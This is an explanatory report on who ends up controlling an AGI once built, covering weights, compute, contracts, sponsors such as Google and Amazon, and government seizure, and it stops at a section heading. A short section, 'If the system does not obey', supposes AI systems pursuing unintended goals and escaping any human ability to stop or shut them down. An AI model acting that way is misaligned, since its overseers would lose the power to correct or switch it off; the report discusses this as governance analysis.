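# Who controls artificial general intelligence once a team has built it

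## What it means for a team to control what it has built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people do it. Other definitions differ slightly. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the cognitive tests psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, requires a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises his wording for leaving out physical skills such as locomotion. The omission matters little for who ends up in charge, because the abilities that would make the system worth taking from its builders, such as research, programming, planning and persuasion, are all cognitive.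 People dispute whether present systems already count as AGI, but the question of control is the same whoever is right. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that they do, though according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither stated a test. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, had rejected earlier claims of this kind.

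The team is the people who design, train and run the system, including those who lead them day to day. The sponsor is the organisation that supplies the team's money, computers or legal standing. It may be a parent company, an investor, a cloud provider or a state. A team can build an AGI and still have very little control over it, where control means the power to decide who may use the system, what they may use it for, and whether it runs at all.

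### An example laboratory

A hypothetical laboratory has just trained an AGI. Of its 1,000 employees, 200 have access to the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and 20 decide what to release, to whom and on what terms. The laboratory owns no data centre. It trained the model, and still runs it, on the cloud of its sponsor, a large technology company that also provided most of the money. The laboratory's nearest rival is four months behind.

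*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, puts the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year and the growth in computing power (compute) used to train leading models at about fivefold. Together these raise "effective compute" roughly fifteenfold a year, so a four-month lead amounts to a factor of $15^{1/3}$, or about 2.5. On that arithmetic, the rival could close the gap today if it found two and a half times as much compute and knew how to use it. But the rates come from years in which people did the research, and they may be a poor guide to a period in which an AGI does it.

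### Five things that different people may hold

Control depends on at least five separate things: the weights, the compute to run them, legal title, the authority to decide on release and use, and the knowledge needed to rebuild the system. In the example laboratory, different parties hold them from the first day.

The weights contain the results of most of the laboratory's spending. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) calls them the "crown jewels" because they embody the data, compute and algorithmic improvements that went into training, and someone with a copy can skip all of that. That person needs only the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training began, and enough compute to run it. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

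"Access" to a model can mean being able to use it, modify it or copy its weights. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and most jobs do not require anyone to read the whole file, so a company can put it behind interfaces that make copying difficult. Some of the 200 may use or modify the model every day without being able to take a copy out of the building. The sponsor's engineers maintain the machines that store the file, but whether they could read it depends on encryption and on who holds the keys, which can't be determined from an organisation chart.

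Compute has two uses, running the present model and training the next one. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, but anyone who wants an AGI to do the work of a large research organisation needs a data centre. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration judged in *Competition Innovation Research* that publishing a model's weights would probably change little among the most advanced developers, because compute and other resources are so scarce. One company expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, when leading universities had hundreds.

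Whoever runs the computers can also turn them off. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) distinguish instructing a system from controlling it. They reserve "control" for means that still work when ordinary instructions fail, such as shutting the system down or dismantling it. They treat unplugging as special because it overrides every other channel. In the example, the sponsor can unplug the system, although the 20 give the instructions.

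Legal title is a claim that a court will enforce. Employment contracts commonly assign what staff make to the employer, and a funding contract can also give the sponsor a licence, an option to buy, or a right to the model if the laboratory defaults. Title alone does not enable its holder to run the model, but the holder can ask a court to stop others from running it. This works only as long as a state is willing to enforce the court's orders.

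Another form of control is the authority to approve or refuse a release, a customer or a use. This is closest to what people usually mean by control, and it is the easiest form to lose because it depends on other people doing what the 20 decide. The staff have to carry out the decision, and the sponsor has to leave the machines on. The 20 also have to agree with each other. Critch and Krueger treat an institution as a single decision-maker only where it is organised and united enough to behave like one person, and they leave open when that is so. In 2017, OpenAI's founders fell out over who would control the company, years before it had a commercially valuable product.

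Knowledge is the hardest of the five to confiscate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find it spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and some of the most valuable pieces are small. Experts at their workshop said the attention mechanism behind today's language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call. RAND points out that many more people need to know a model's architecture than need to read its weights. In the example, a good part of the 1,000 would therefore know something useful, and perhaps a few dozen would know enough to lead a second attempt.

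Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rate know-how for building AGI above any single model in one respect, because a copy of the weights lets its holder use one system, whereas know-how lets its holder build its successors. But they add that a training recipe is useful only to people who also have compute, data and engineers. Its value lasts until a better method replaces it or somebody else discovers it independently, which can take anything from weeks to years. *Is the cat out of the bag*, an essay on who knows how to make AGI, argues that most capable engineers outside the leading companies lag only because they lack compute, capital and intent. If that is right, a team left with only its knowledge has the least scarce of the things needed to build AGI.

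Suppose the example laboratory's funding contract hands the model to the sponsor if the laboratory misses a payment, and it misses one. The sponsor now legally owns the model, and it already owned the compute. It replaces the directors, so the 20 lose their authority, and cancels the log-ins that gave the 200 access to the weights. In disgust, 150 people resign and set up a new company. They remember which data helped, which training runs failed and why, but they still have to raise money, find a data centre and train again. If that takes six months, the rival will already have had its own AGI for two months when they finish. Trade-secret law may also forbid them to use part of what they remember.

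In the meantime, the sponsor has lost 150 experts but can ask the AGI the questions they worked on. The better the AGI answers, the less the walkout hurts the sponsor.

### Three outcomes

Critch and Krueger give four reasons to doubt that the builders of a powerful system will keep it to themselves. Outsiders will want to own it or share control of it. The creators may disagree about its use, especially if they never settled the matter because they didn't expect to succeed. They can make money by selling copies. And other research groups will want to replicate the system once they see that it is possible. Critch and Krueger conclude that soon after such a system works, there will probably be incentives for more people to gain a share of control, or for someone to reproduce what it does. They call this the multiplicity thesis.

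That claim is about incentives, and "soon" isn't a specific length of time. Outsiders may want control and fail to get it. The four pressures also don't all push the same way, since a sponsor that takes over the system will usually want to stop the copying. They can lead to three outcomes, which differ in who ends up making the decisions.

| Outcome | Who decides | What the team keeps | How soon it happens |
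|---|---|---|---|
| Capture by one organisation | The sponsor, a state or another single body | Its knowledge, and often its jobs | Within days if the captor already has the compute and the title; months or more if it needs a court or a new law |
| Diffusion | Everyone who has a version and the compute to run it | Its own copy, but no power to refuse anyone else | On the day the weights leak; otherwise when rivals catch up, after four months in the example |
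| Short exclusive period | The team, which in practice means the 20 | All it had at the start, with the compute still on loan | At once; it ends when the lead runs out or a captor steps in |

In a mild case of diffusion, one rival finishes its own system, and two groups of 20 people decide instead of one. *AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) describes an extreme case, in which a very large number of people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. Bergal thinks this is more likely if software rather than compute limits progress, and if organisations are bad at keeping software secret.

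A team that publishes its system's weights, making it an open-weight model, gives up much of its control in a single step. NTIA notes that others can then adapt the model outside the developer's intended scope, with far less skill, money and compute than training one from scratch would take. RAND adds that securing particular copies no longer has any value after publication.

One outcome can follow another within months. In the example, the 20 have the only AGI in the world on the first day. In the second month the sponsor invokes its contract and captures the system, ending the team's exclusive period. In the fourth month the rival finishes its own AGI, so the sponsor controls one of two. Capture can also happen twice, with the sponsor taking the system from the team and the state taking it from the sponsor. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives the reason to expect the second step: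 a government starts with far more hard power than a company, can watch what the company does, and can take it over by force or by threat.

The order of capture and diffusion matters because a court or a new government can reverse a capture, but nobody can recall published weights. Anyone who captures the system after its weights have spread gets one copy among many. The exception would be a holder who had already gained a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. So even two months in the lead could matter. The 20 could use them to publish the weights, bind themselves and the sponsor to terms, or put the system to work on whatever they think most urgent.

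### If the system does not obey

This report assumes that the system does what its holders tell it, including any who acquired it yesterday. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the dangers of AI by cause into misuse by people, misalignment (systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and systemic effects such as the concentration of power. The assumption excludes misalignment in order to isolate the question of who controls the system, but nobody has shown that it will hold.

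Without it, most of the five holdings lose their value. The owner of the weights can copy them but can't direct the system. Title becomes mainly a liability, and which of the 20 wins an argument about use no longer matters if the system will do something else. Compute keeps its value longest, because its holder can switch off the machines without the system's cooperation, so long as every copy is on machines that somebody can reach. Critch and Krueger also consider systems whose effects no group of humans could stop even if everyone agreed to. In that case the capture and the exclusive period are both over, whatever the contracts say, because no person is in control.

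If the system obeyed most of the time but sometimes failed in ways that only its builders could recognise, their knowledge would matter more than if it always obeyed. The sponsor in the example could still cancel the log-ins, but it would have good reason to want the 150 back.

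## The case that the funding company takes control

The sponsor in the example laboratory could take over within days because it already owned the computers and had a contract that gave it the rest. People who expect companies to capture AGI think nearly every team able to build it will be in a similar position because of the cost. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used $8.95 billion of compute in the first half of 2026, and at least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A few hundred researchers can't pay that much, so somebody else pays and asks for rights in return. The team grants those rights when it most needs the money and AGI is still hypothetical, so they seem to be worth little, but once the AGI works they may be worth more than anything else either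 side owns.

On this view, the company that employs the team already legally owns what the team builds. The sponsor either owns that company or supplies something it can't do without, so the sponsor doesn't have to seize anything.

The parties also cannot settle every use of an AGI beforehand. The owner of an asset normally has the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open, which economists call the residual right of control. If the contract doesn't cover whether the AGI may trade shares or advise an army, the owner decides. Some companies try to settle more of these questions in advance, as Microsoft and OpenAI did with their agreement on AGI, but a more capable system will have more uses that its makers did not foresee.

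### From the employment contract to the boardroom

Lawyers drafting the clause that gives an employer its staff's work prefer "hereby assigns" to "agrees to assign", because the first transfers the right as soon as the invention exists, while the second may require another signature. In California, these clauses cannot cover what employees develop in their own time and without the employer's equipment, unless it relates to the employer's business or research. That exception does not protect an AGI that staff trained at work on the company's machines. So none of the 1,000 people in the example owns any part of the system as its inventor, and they have a legal say in it only to the extent that they have a say in the company.

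Trade-secret law matters more for the weights than patents or copyright. To get a patent, the company would have to publish how the invention works. Copyright is uncertain because an optimisation procedure produced the numbers and no person wrote them. US federal law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An encrypted file of weights fits that description quite well. The owner can claim damages and a court order against further use. In extraordinary cases a court can order the seizure of a copy before hearing the other side, and deliberate theft is a crime.

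This protection doesn't cover an employee's general skill or a method that a rival discovers independently. California also voids most promises not to work for a competitor, so a company there can keep the model and still lose the people who made it.

Even a team that owned its weights would need somewhere to run them. Moving a leading model from one cloud to another is slow, because engineers fit the training software to a particular chip and network, and the other cloud may have no spare capacity. Economists call this problem hold-up. Once one party has made investments that are useful only with a particular partner, that partner can demand better terms until leaving becomes the better option. Suppose the example laboratory, which has a four-month lead, would need five months to move. The sponsor could eliminate that lead by refusing to renew the cloud contract, without claiming any right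 to the model.

Investors who hold ordinary shares can vote to elect directors. Investors in young companies often also negotiate a seat on the board, a veto over a sale, or a "drag-along" right, which lets a majority of shareholders force the others to join in a sale. Lenders have little say while the company pays its debts. When it stops paying, they can claim whatever it pledged as security or take the company to a bankruptcy court.

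The power to appoint managers may be the most useful, because an owner can use it without a dispute over ownership. Directors choose the chief executive, who sets budgets and reporting lines and decides which group gets the next delivery of chips. An owner who dislikes the team's caution about releases can give the release decision to another department, or merge the team into a larger unit with a different head. The 20 people in the example may all keep their jobs and salaries, but somebody else would make the decisions.

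### DeepMind and Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, and sold it to Google in 2014. According to aibookreview's *Book Review*, a discussion of the DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, the conditions of the sale included some independence from Google and keeping the headquarters in London. The founders also wanted an ethics board to oversee the technology and a ban on its military use. DeepMind later declined to reveal who sat on the ethics board, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it constrained anyone.

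Google was now DeepMind's only shareholder, so DeepMind couldn't change its legal form without Google's consent. The founders spent years trying to get Google to agree to more independence. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), one of their ideas was a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use. They reasoned that no single corporate entity should control AI as powerful as what they were developing.

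Google's reasons are harder to establish, because the report relies on unnamed people who knew the founders' plans. Google plausibly did not want to keep paying for research whose most valuable result it might be unable to use. Refusing also carried little risk for Google, because DeepMind had no other backer on that scale, and founders who left would have had to leave behind the code, the computers and the name.

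DeepMind's founders had wanted somebody other than Google to have the final say, but in April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over. He said that an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its applications, and that senior Google executives would fill most of the seats.

Two years later, in April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI group, to form Google DeepMind, because OpenAI's ChatGPT had alarmed the company. Hassabis ran the combined unit, so he gained researchers, compute and responsibility for Google's main models. But DeepMind was no longer a separate organisation that Google could make independent. When two groups have pooled their code and training runs, it is hard to determine which part of the next model one of them would be entitled to take if it left.

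The team kept its London base, most of its name, its founder as chief executive and room for long scientific projects. One of these, AlphaFold, predicts the structure of proteins and helped Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper win a Nobel prize in 2024. But outsiders could not verify that the team had any power to refuse Google a product or a customer.

Even the founder stopped running the unit in August 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Hassabis became the unit's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, took charge as a senior vice-president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis told staff that the decision was his own and that he wanted time for "the big picture". That may well be true, but a manager in Google's ordinary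 hierarchy now ran the laboratory day to day in place of a founder, and no outside body had to approve the change.

The DeepMind case has a weakness as evidence that the funding company takes control. The founders sold DeepMind to Google long before anyone had an AGI to fight over, and then could not negotiate control back. A team that never sells itself might be better able to keep control.

### Anthropic's sponsors

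Anthropic took its sponsors' money without giving up the votes. In October 2026 it filed a prospectus for a stock-market listing, which it amended in November. Under the amended version, Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. At the planned price of $70 to $78 a share, the two stakes would be worth $260 billion to $290 billion.

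Both companies hold Class N shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), holders of this class are mainly strategic business partners and have no votes except where the law requires one. The shares generally turn into voting stock only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Those buyers would be in the minority, because a company owned by the seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. Anthropic expects this structure to make it harder to carry out an unwanted merger or remove directors, according to CNBC reporting relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

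The votes that the law does require are of limited use. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and Delaware gives a class of shareholders a vote mainly on charter changes that would harm that class. Amazon would hold 33.9% of Class N and Google 31.6%, so together they could block such a change. That vote protects their investment but doesn't let them decide who may use Claude.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
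| Stake after the planned listing | 14.7% | 13.7% |
| Votes on general matters | None | None |
| Ownership cap | 12% | 14.99% |
| Least that Anthropic must spend on its cloud | $110.0 billion, to 2036 | $121.3 billion, to 2033 |
| Further funding on offer | Up to $15 billion, in parts that depend on computing capacity | Up to $30 billion, which Google can tie to revenue targets |

Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports the caps and adds that Amazon chose not to waive its cap. Press reports don't explain how a 12% cap fits with a 14.7% stake, and the two percentages may count different sets of shares. If Amazon converted all its notes (loans that it can exchange for shares), it would own 23.8% and still have no votes. Amazon has no board seat or board observer, according to Mint's *Explained*.

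Ownership, then, gives neither sponsor control. The harder question is what they can do as suppliers.

Anthropic owes the minimum payments whether or not it uses the machines. If it spends less than $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, it must pay the difference, and Mint reports that it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. Including $44.9 billion to Microsoft, its minimum commitments to the three cloud providers total $276.2 billion. But Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the providers deliver capacity. This gives Anthropic some protection against the most direct threat, which is that Amazon could switch off the machines running Claude to get its way. Amazon would lose the income from those machines and probably give Anthropic grounds to cancel.

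A supplier has more influence over capacity that it hasn't yet promised. Anthropic reports that its customers want more than its compute can serve, so a cloud provider can harm it just by supplying other customers first. The company acknowledged that dependence on a few partners could "adversely affect our access to compute", according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). These partners also compete with Anthropic and can see its prices and commercial terms.

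The clouds of Google, Amazon and Microsoft also accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. A cloud company that wanted a concession from Anthropic could start recommending its own models to customers who buy Anthropic's through its cloud. Doing so openly would be risky, since Anthropic's ties to these companies have already drawn the attention of competition authorities.

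None of this lets Amazon choose Claude's users, but it would make stopping sales very expensive for Anthropic. If Anthropic finished an AGI and kept it off the market for two years to study the risks, it would still owe the minimum payments. A long pause could also cost it new funding. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon releases its money as capacity reaches agreed milestones and that Google can tie its own to revenue. Meanwhile, customers for Anthropic's older models could leave at any time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, sees this mismatch between fixed payments and customers who are free to leave as a threat to the company's margins.

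Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, more than twice the company's annualized revenue in mid-2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, says Anthropic had $131 billion in hand. With no income and no other costs, that would cover the five deals for about 15 months. Sales of older models would make the money last longer, for as long as customers still wanted them. Anthropic's own finance department would therefore ask for the AGI to be released, even if no sponsor ordered it.

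A supplier that lends to a laboratory could gain control of it through the debt. Rijo describes $42 billion of notes from the chip designer Broadcom that cover Anthropic's chip rent, at 9% interest that is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. At that rate, a debt grows by 54% in five years. A company that can't pay has to bargain with its creditors over everything it has, including the model weights, even if those creditors hold no voting shares. Anthropic has $131 billion in hand and is far from that point, but a smaller laboratory with similar contracts might reach it quickly after one disappointing model.

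Having several sponsors mostly helps Anthropic survive the loss of one. It runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. At that rate, a laboratory that lost one of two equal suppliers, and so half its compute, would be set back by roughly $\ln 2 / \ln 15 \approx 0.26$ years, or about three months. Losing one of three equal suppliers would set it back by less than two months. If the example laboratory lost its only cloud, it would have nothing to run the model on until it moved to another.

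By this estimate, a four-month lead would barely survive a quarrel with one of two sponsors. The estimate is too optimistic in assuming that work moves easily between different chips, and probably too pessimistic in assuming that the remaining suppliers offer nothing extra. If Amazon fell out with Anthropic, Google would have good reason to help, both to gain business and to stop Amazon from taking control. Having several sponsors doesn't protect a team against a demand they all share, such as payment on time, or an order from a government they must all obey.

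Timing also helps to explain why Anthropic got better terms than DeepMind. DeepMind's founders sold the whole company when hardly anybody was bidding for AGI laboratories. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic from 2023 onwards, when each had reason to fear that the other would become Anthropic's only large backer. According to Infobae, their notes convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05, a small fraction of the planned listing price, so they have made an enormous profit without getting votes. They might not accept those terms from a team that expected to finish an AGI next year, because a share of the profits is worth much less if the people who control the AGI can decide whether there will be any.

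### When the sponsor needs the team

A sponsor with every legal right still needs people who are willing to work for it. OpenAI's directors learned this in November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive and had to take him back within days. Google's troubles in 2026 developed more slowly. By August, several of its leading researchers, including a co-lead of its Gemini models, had left for rival laboratories, and Axios reports growing protest among Google DeepMind's employees. Although Google owned the weights, the data centres and the patents, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, which some people at the company attributed partly to low morale.

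Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, left in the same month after 27 years at Google. He and three well-known colleagues who left with him founded Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit). Dean told the New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. DeepMind's founders had tried and failed to negotiate a legal form of their own choosing, and Dean and his colleagues got something close to that by leaving. But they had to start without Gemini, and Google will invest in the company and provide its cloud services.

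A sponsor needs its team most before the system works. During a training run, only a few people may know why it keeps failing. If they leave, the sponsor loses the time it takes to replace them, which matters most when its lead is short. If the sponsor in the example needed six months to find and train new people, a walkout before the AGI was finished would give the rival the lead. The threat of a walkout is credible if staff can join the rival the following week, but weaker if their contracts make them wait.

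Once the system works, the same walkout harms the sponsor much less, because the AGI can do some of the work of the staff who left. Staff who want a say in how the company uses the system therefore have to ask for it while the sponsor still depends on them. At that stage the question seems least urgent, and asking may lead the sponsor to withdraw its funding.

Even then the sponsor may refuse. Google needed DeepMind's researchers throughout the years of negotiation and spent heavily to keep them. It could satisfy most of them with salaries, computers and freedom to do science, and it had less to lose by providing these than by giving up control of an AGI. The founders could have resigned together to see whether Google would give in, but Suleyman moved to a policy job at Google at the end of 2019, and Hassabis stayed.

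## The case that a government takes control

People who expect a government to take control of AGI often begin with the scientists who built the first atomic bombs. Those scientists were indispensable to the invention but had almost no influence on its use. They had less bargaining power than DeepMind's founders had with Google, because the US Army ran the project, owned the plants, and guarded the uranium and plutonium.

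### The scientists of the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British mission in 1944. He had joined because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and he resigned late that year when he learned that the Germans had no serious programme. American security officers suspected him of spying for the Soviet Union, and he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. His departure persuaded nobody else to leave and did not delay the project.

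The project's Chicago laboratory had finished most of its share of the work by the spring of 1945, so its scientists had time to think about what would follow. A committee under James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, completed a report on 11 June and took it to the office of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. The committee argued that the United States could not keep the underlying physics to itself for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust it would need to negotiate international control of nuclear weapons. The committee recommended demonstrating the bomb first, before observers from many countries, in a desert or on a barren island.

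By then officials had practically decided to use the bomb. On 1 June a committee Stimson had set up to advise on atomic policy recommended using it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The committee asked its four scientific advisers, among them Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, to consider a demonstration. They replied on 16 June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. The government could therefore follow these more senior scientists and reject the Chicago scientists' advice.

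On 17 July, Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed the petition, but Oppenheimer would not let it circulate at Los Alamos. Szilard sent it through official channels, and the office of General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until 1 August. Truman almost certainly did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later.

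The Army controlled the only lawful route to the president, and anyone who had gone to the newspapers would have committed a crime. The scientists also disagreed. In a July poll of 150 Chicago staff, 46% preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Another 26% wanted a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, 15% wanted the most militarily effective use, and 11% wanted no use in the war. By the time the scientists objected, the Army no longer needed them much. Szilard had the most bargaining power in 1939 and 1940, when few other people could have explained how a bomb might work, but he was then asking the government for money.

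The Manhattan Project scientists had more influence after the war, when they were free to speak in public. Many of them lobbied Congress against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy, and Congress put a civilian commission in charge instead.

### How Britain lost its share

The law that created the commission also cut off Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, had calculated in 1940 that a bomb needed only a small amount of uranium-235, and about two dozen members of the British mission later worked at Los Alamos. In return, the United States promised in the Quebec Agreement of 1943 not to use the bomb against anyone else without British consent. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park that full collaboration would continue after the war until both sides ended it.

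These agreements were secret, and the members of Congress who drafted the Atomic Energy Act didn't know about them. Truman signed the act on 1 August 1946. It made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissile material in the country and of nearly every plant that could produce it. It also created a category of "restricted data", which covered the design of weapons and the production of fissile material for them. The commission could not share this data with other countries. Lawyers call the information "born secret", because the restriction applies from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

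British scientists could no longer lawfully learn what their former American colleagues were doing with their joint work, but they still remembered that work. William Penney, who had been at Los Alamos, led a British programme that tested a bomb in October 1952, after the Soviet Union had ended the American monopoly. In 1958, Congress changed the law so that Britain and the United States could work together again.

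The Manhattan Project is in one respect a weaker precedent than it looks, because the American government had paid for it from early on and didn't have to take the bomb from anyone. Its scientists were in much the same position as DeepMind's after the sale to Google. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a better guide to what a state might do to a private AGI laboratory. Congress passed it only after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, and it banned private ownership of a whole class of material and restricted what people could say about their own ideas.

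### Why a state might not leave AGI in private hands

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AGI to automate AI research and, perhaps within a year, produce systems far more capable than people. The first country to have them could design new weapons, disable an enemy's forces and win a war against a rival only a year or two behind. He argues that no government that understood this would let a start-up decide what to do with such a system, just as none would have let a start-up improvise the atomic bomb.

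He adds two arguments that don't depend on beating a foreign rival. The first is that a private company can't protect its model's weights from a major power's intelligence service, which would be willing to bribe, blackmail or infiltrate its staff. The second is that a chief executive who commanded such a system might be able to overthrow the government. Armies guard against this with a chain of command, courts and long experience, but a company has only a board, which it may have chosen itself.

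Aschenbrenner expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with the companies that build its aircraft, or a joint venture between laboratories, cloud providers and the government, with the core researchers working at a secure site. He doesn't think the state has to buy or seize the laboratories. He expects officials to ignore the matter until the evidence alarms them and then to act very quickly, as they did with Covid-19. He expects some form of government project in 2027 or 2028.

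His premises give a state strong reasons to intervene, but some require less intervention than others. A state that feared theft could guard the building and vet the staff while leaving the 20 people in the example laboratory to decide about releases. If it feared a coup by the chief executive, it could put inspectors inside the company. It has to decide what the system does only if it wants to use the system against an enemy, and then the 20 people must either agree or be replaced. A state takeover meant to prevent a coup by a chief executive also makes a coup by a president easier.

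### Replies to the argument

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok objects that AI is an input to thousands of products rather than a single weapon. It is more like electricity or the microchip, which armies also need and governments mostly buy from private companies, than like the atomic bomb, which had one buyer and no civilian use. A state that took over the laboratories would have to keep serving hospitals, banks and software firms, or lose the growth and tax revenue that make its country strong.

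This is a good reason not to expect a state to run the whole industry. But a state may be able to take only the military part, as happened with nuclear technology. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors, while the government kept the bombs. AI is harder to divide this way because the civilian product and the dangerous one can be the same model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public and offered Mythos 5 to a few organisations, but both are the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. Officials can separate the two by restricting who gets each version, without owning either.

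*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) examines the most complete form of state control. If the United States and its allies merged their efforts, their laboratories would no longer race each other and could be more cautious. China, however, might respond to the merged project by speeding up its own. The effect on security is also uncertain. A single site would be easier to guard than several and would have the state's help, but it would also become the most attractive target in the world for spies.

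A merger's effect on power is clearer. With several projects, customers can switch, governments can compare what different companies tell them, and no single group has the only advanced system. A merger removes those checks. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably be a bad idea, mainly for this reason. A merger would also reduce the team's leverage, because its members could no longer threaten to join a competitor. The sponsor in the example had to worry about a walkout because the rival was hiring, but a state that ran the only project would not.

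Nick Bostrom proposed an alternative in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Companies would develop AGI under safety rules set by the host government and sell shares to investors worldwide, and the law would protect against expropriation. People and governments elsewhere would then own part of the gains, so they would have less reason to start a rival project or sabotage the leading one. Bostrom compares this with a Manhattan Project, a shared laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, and Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries jointly owned communications satellites. He considers his proposal far from ideal but more practical if AGI is close, because company law and stock markets already exist, while a new international body would take years to negotiate.

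Everything else depends on protection from expropriation, which is also the hardest part to guarantee. The host state writes the law that protects the investors and can change it. Widespread ownership may deter a seizure in ordinary times, because the state would be taking property from pension funds at home and from the citizens of its allies. But a government that believed Aschenbrenner would probably go ahead anyway. Foreign owners also gain little say over the system if their shares have few votes, as the planned public shares in Anthropic do. Rich countries would also buy most of the shares.

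### Legal powers short of nationalisation

An American president who seized a laboratory outright would face two legal obstacles. In 1952 the Supreme Court made Truman return the steel mills he had taken over during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised the seizure. The constitution also requires the government to pay the owners. Anthropic's planned listing values it at roughly $1 trillion, about what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year, and a government can get part of what it wants for less.

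| Tool | What the government does | What the team loses | What the team keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement ban | Stops buying, and makes its contractors stop using the product in government work | Revenue and some customers | The system and the right to sell it elsewhere |
| Defense Production Act | Requires the company to fill defence orders before others | The choice of whom to serve first, and possibly on what terms | Ownership, payment and its other customers |
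| Export controls | Requires a licence before foreigners get access | Foreign users and foreign colleagues | Ownership and, if it can sort its users by nationality, its domestic business |
| Classification | Makes it a crime to share information with people who lack clearance | The freedom to publish, to hire whom it likes and to take knowledge elsewhere | Its jobs, for those who get clearance |
| Equity stake | Becomes a shareholder | Part of the profits, and votes if the shares carry them | Day-to-day management |

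Only the Defense Production Act of 1950 comes close to making a company do something against its will. Officials have used it to make companies fill military orders first. It is much less certain that they could use it to obtain a product the company has never made. The government's rules let a company reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. An AI developer could argue that it doesn't supply a model without the usual restrictions, and that its usage policy is one of its usual terms. The government would answer that it wants the same model under a different contract.

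Under the executive order that governs classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A laboratory that works with its own investors' money can therefore discuss its methods freely, which the atomic scientists could not do, unless Congress passes a law for AI like the 1946 act. The laboratory may voluntarily give up that freedom if it takes a defence contract to develop the system.

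### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

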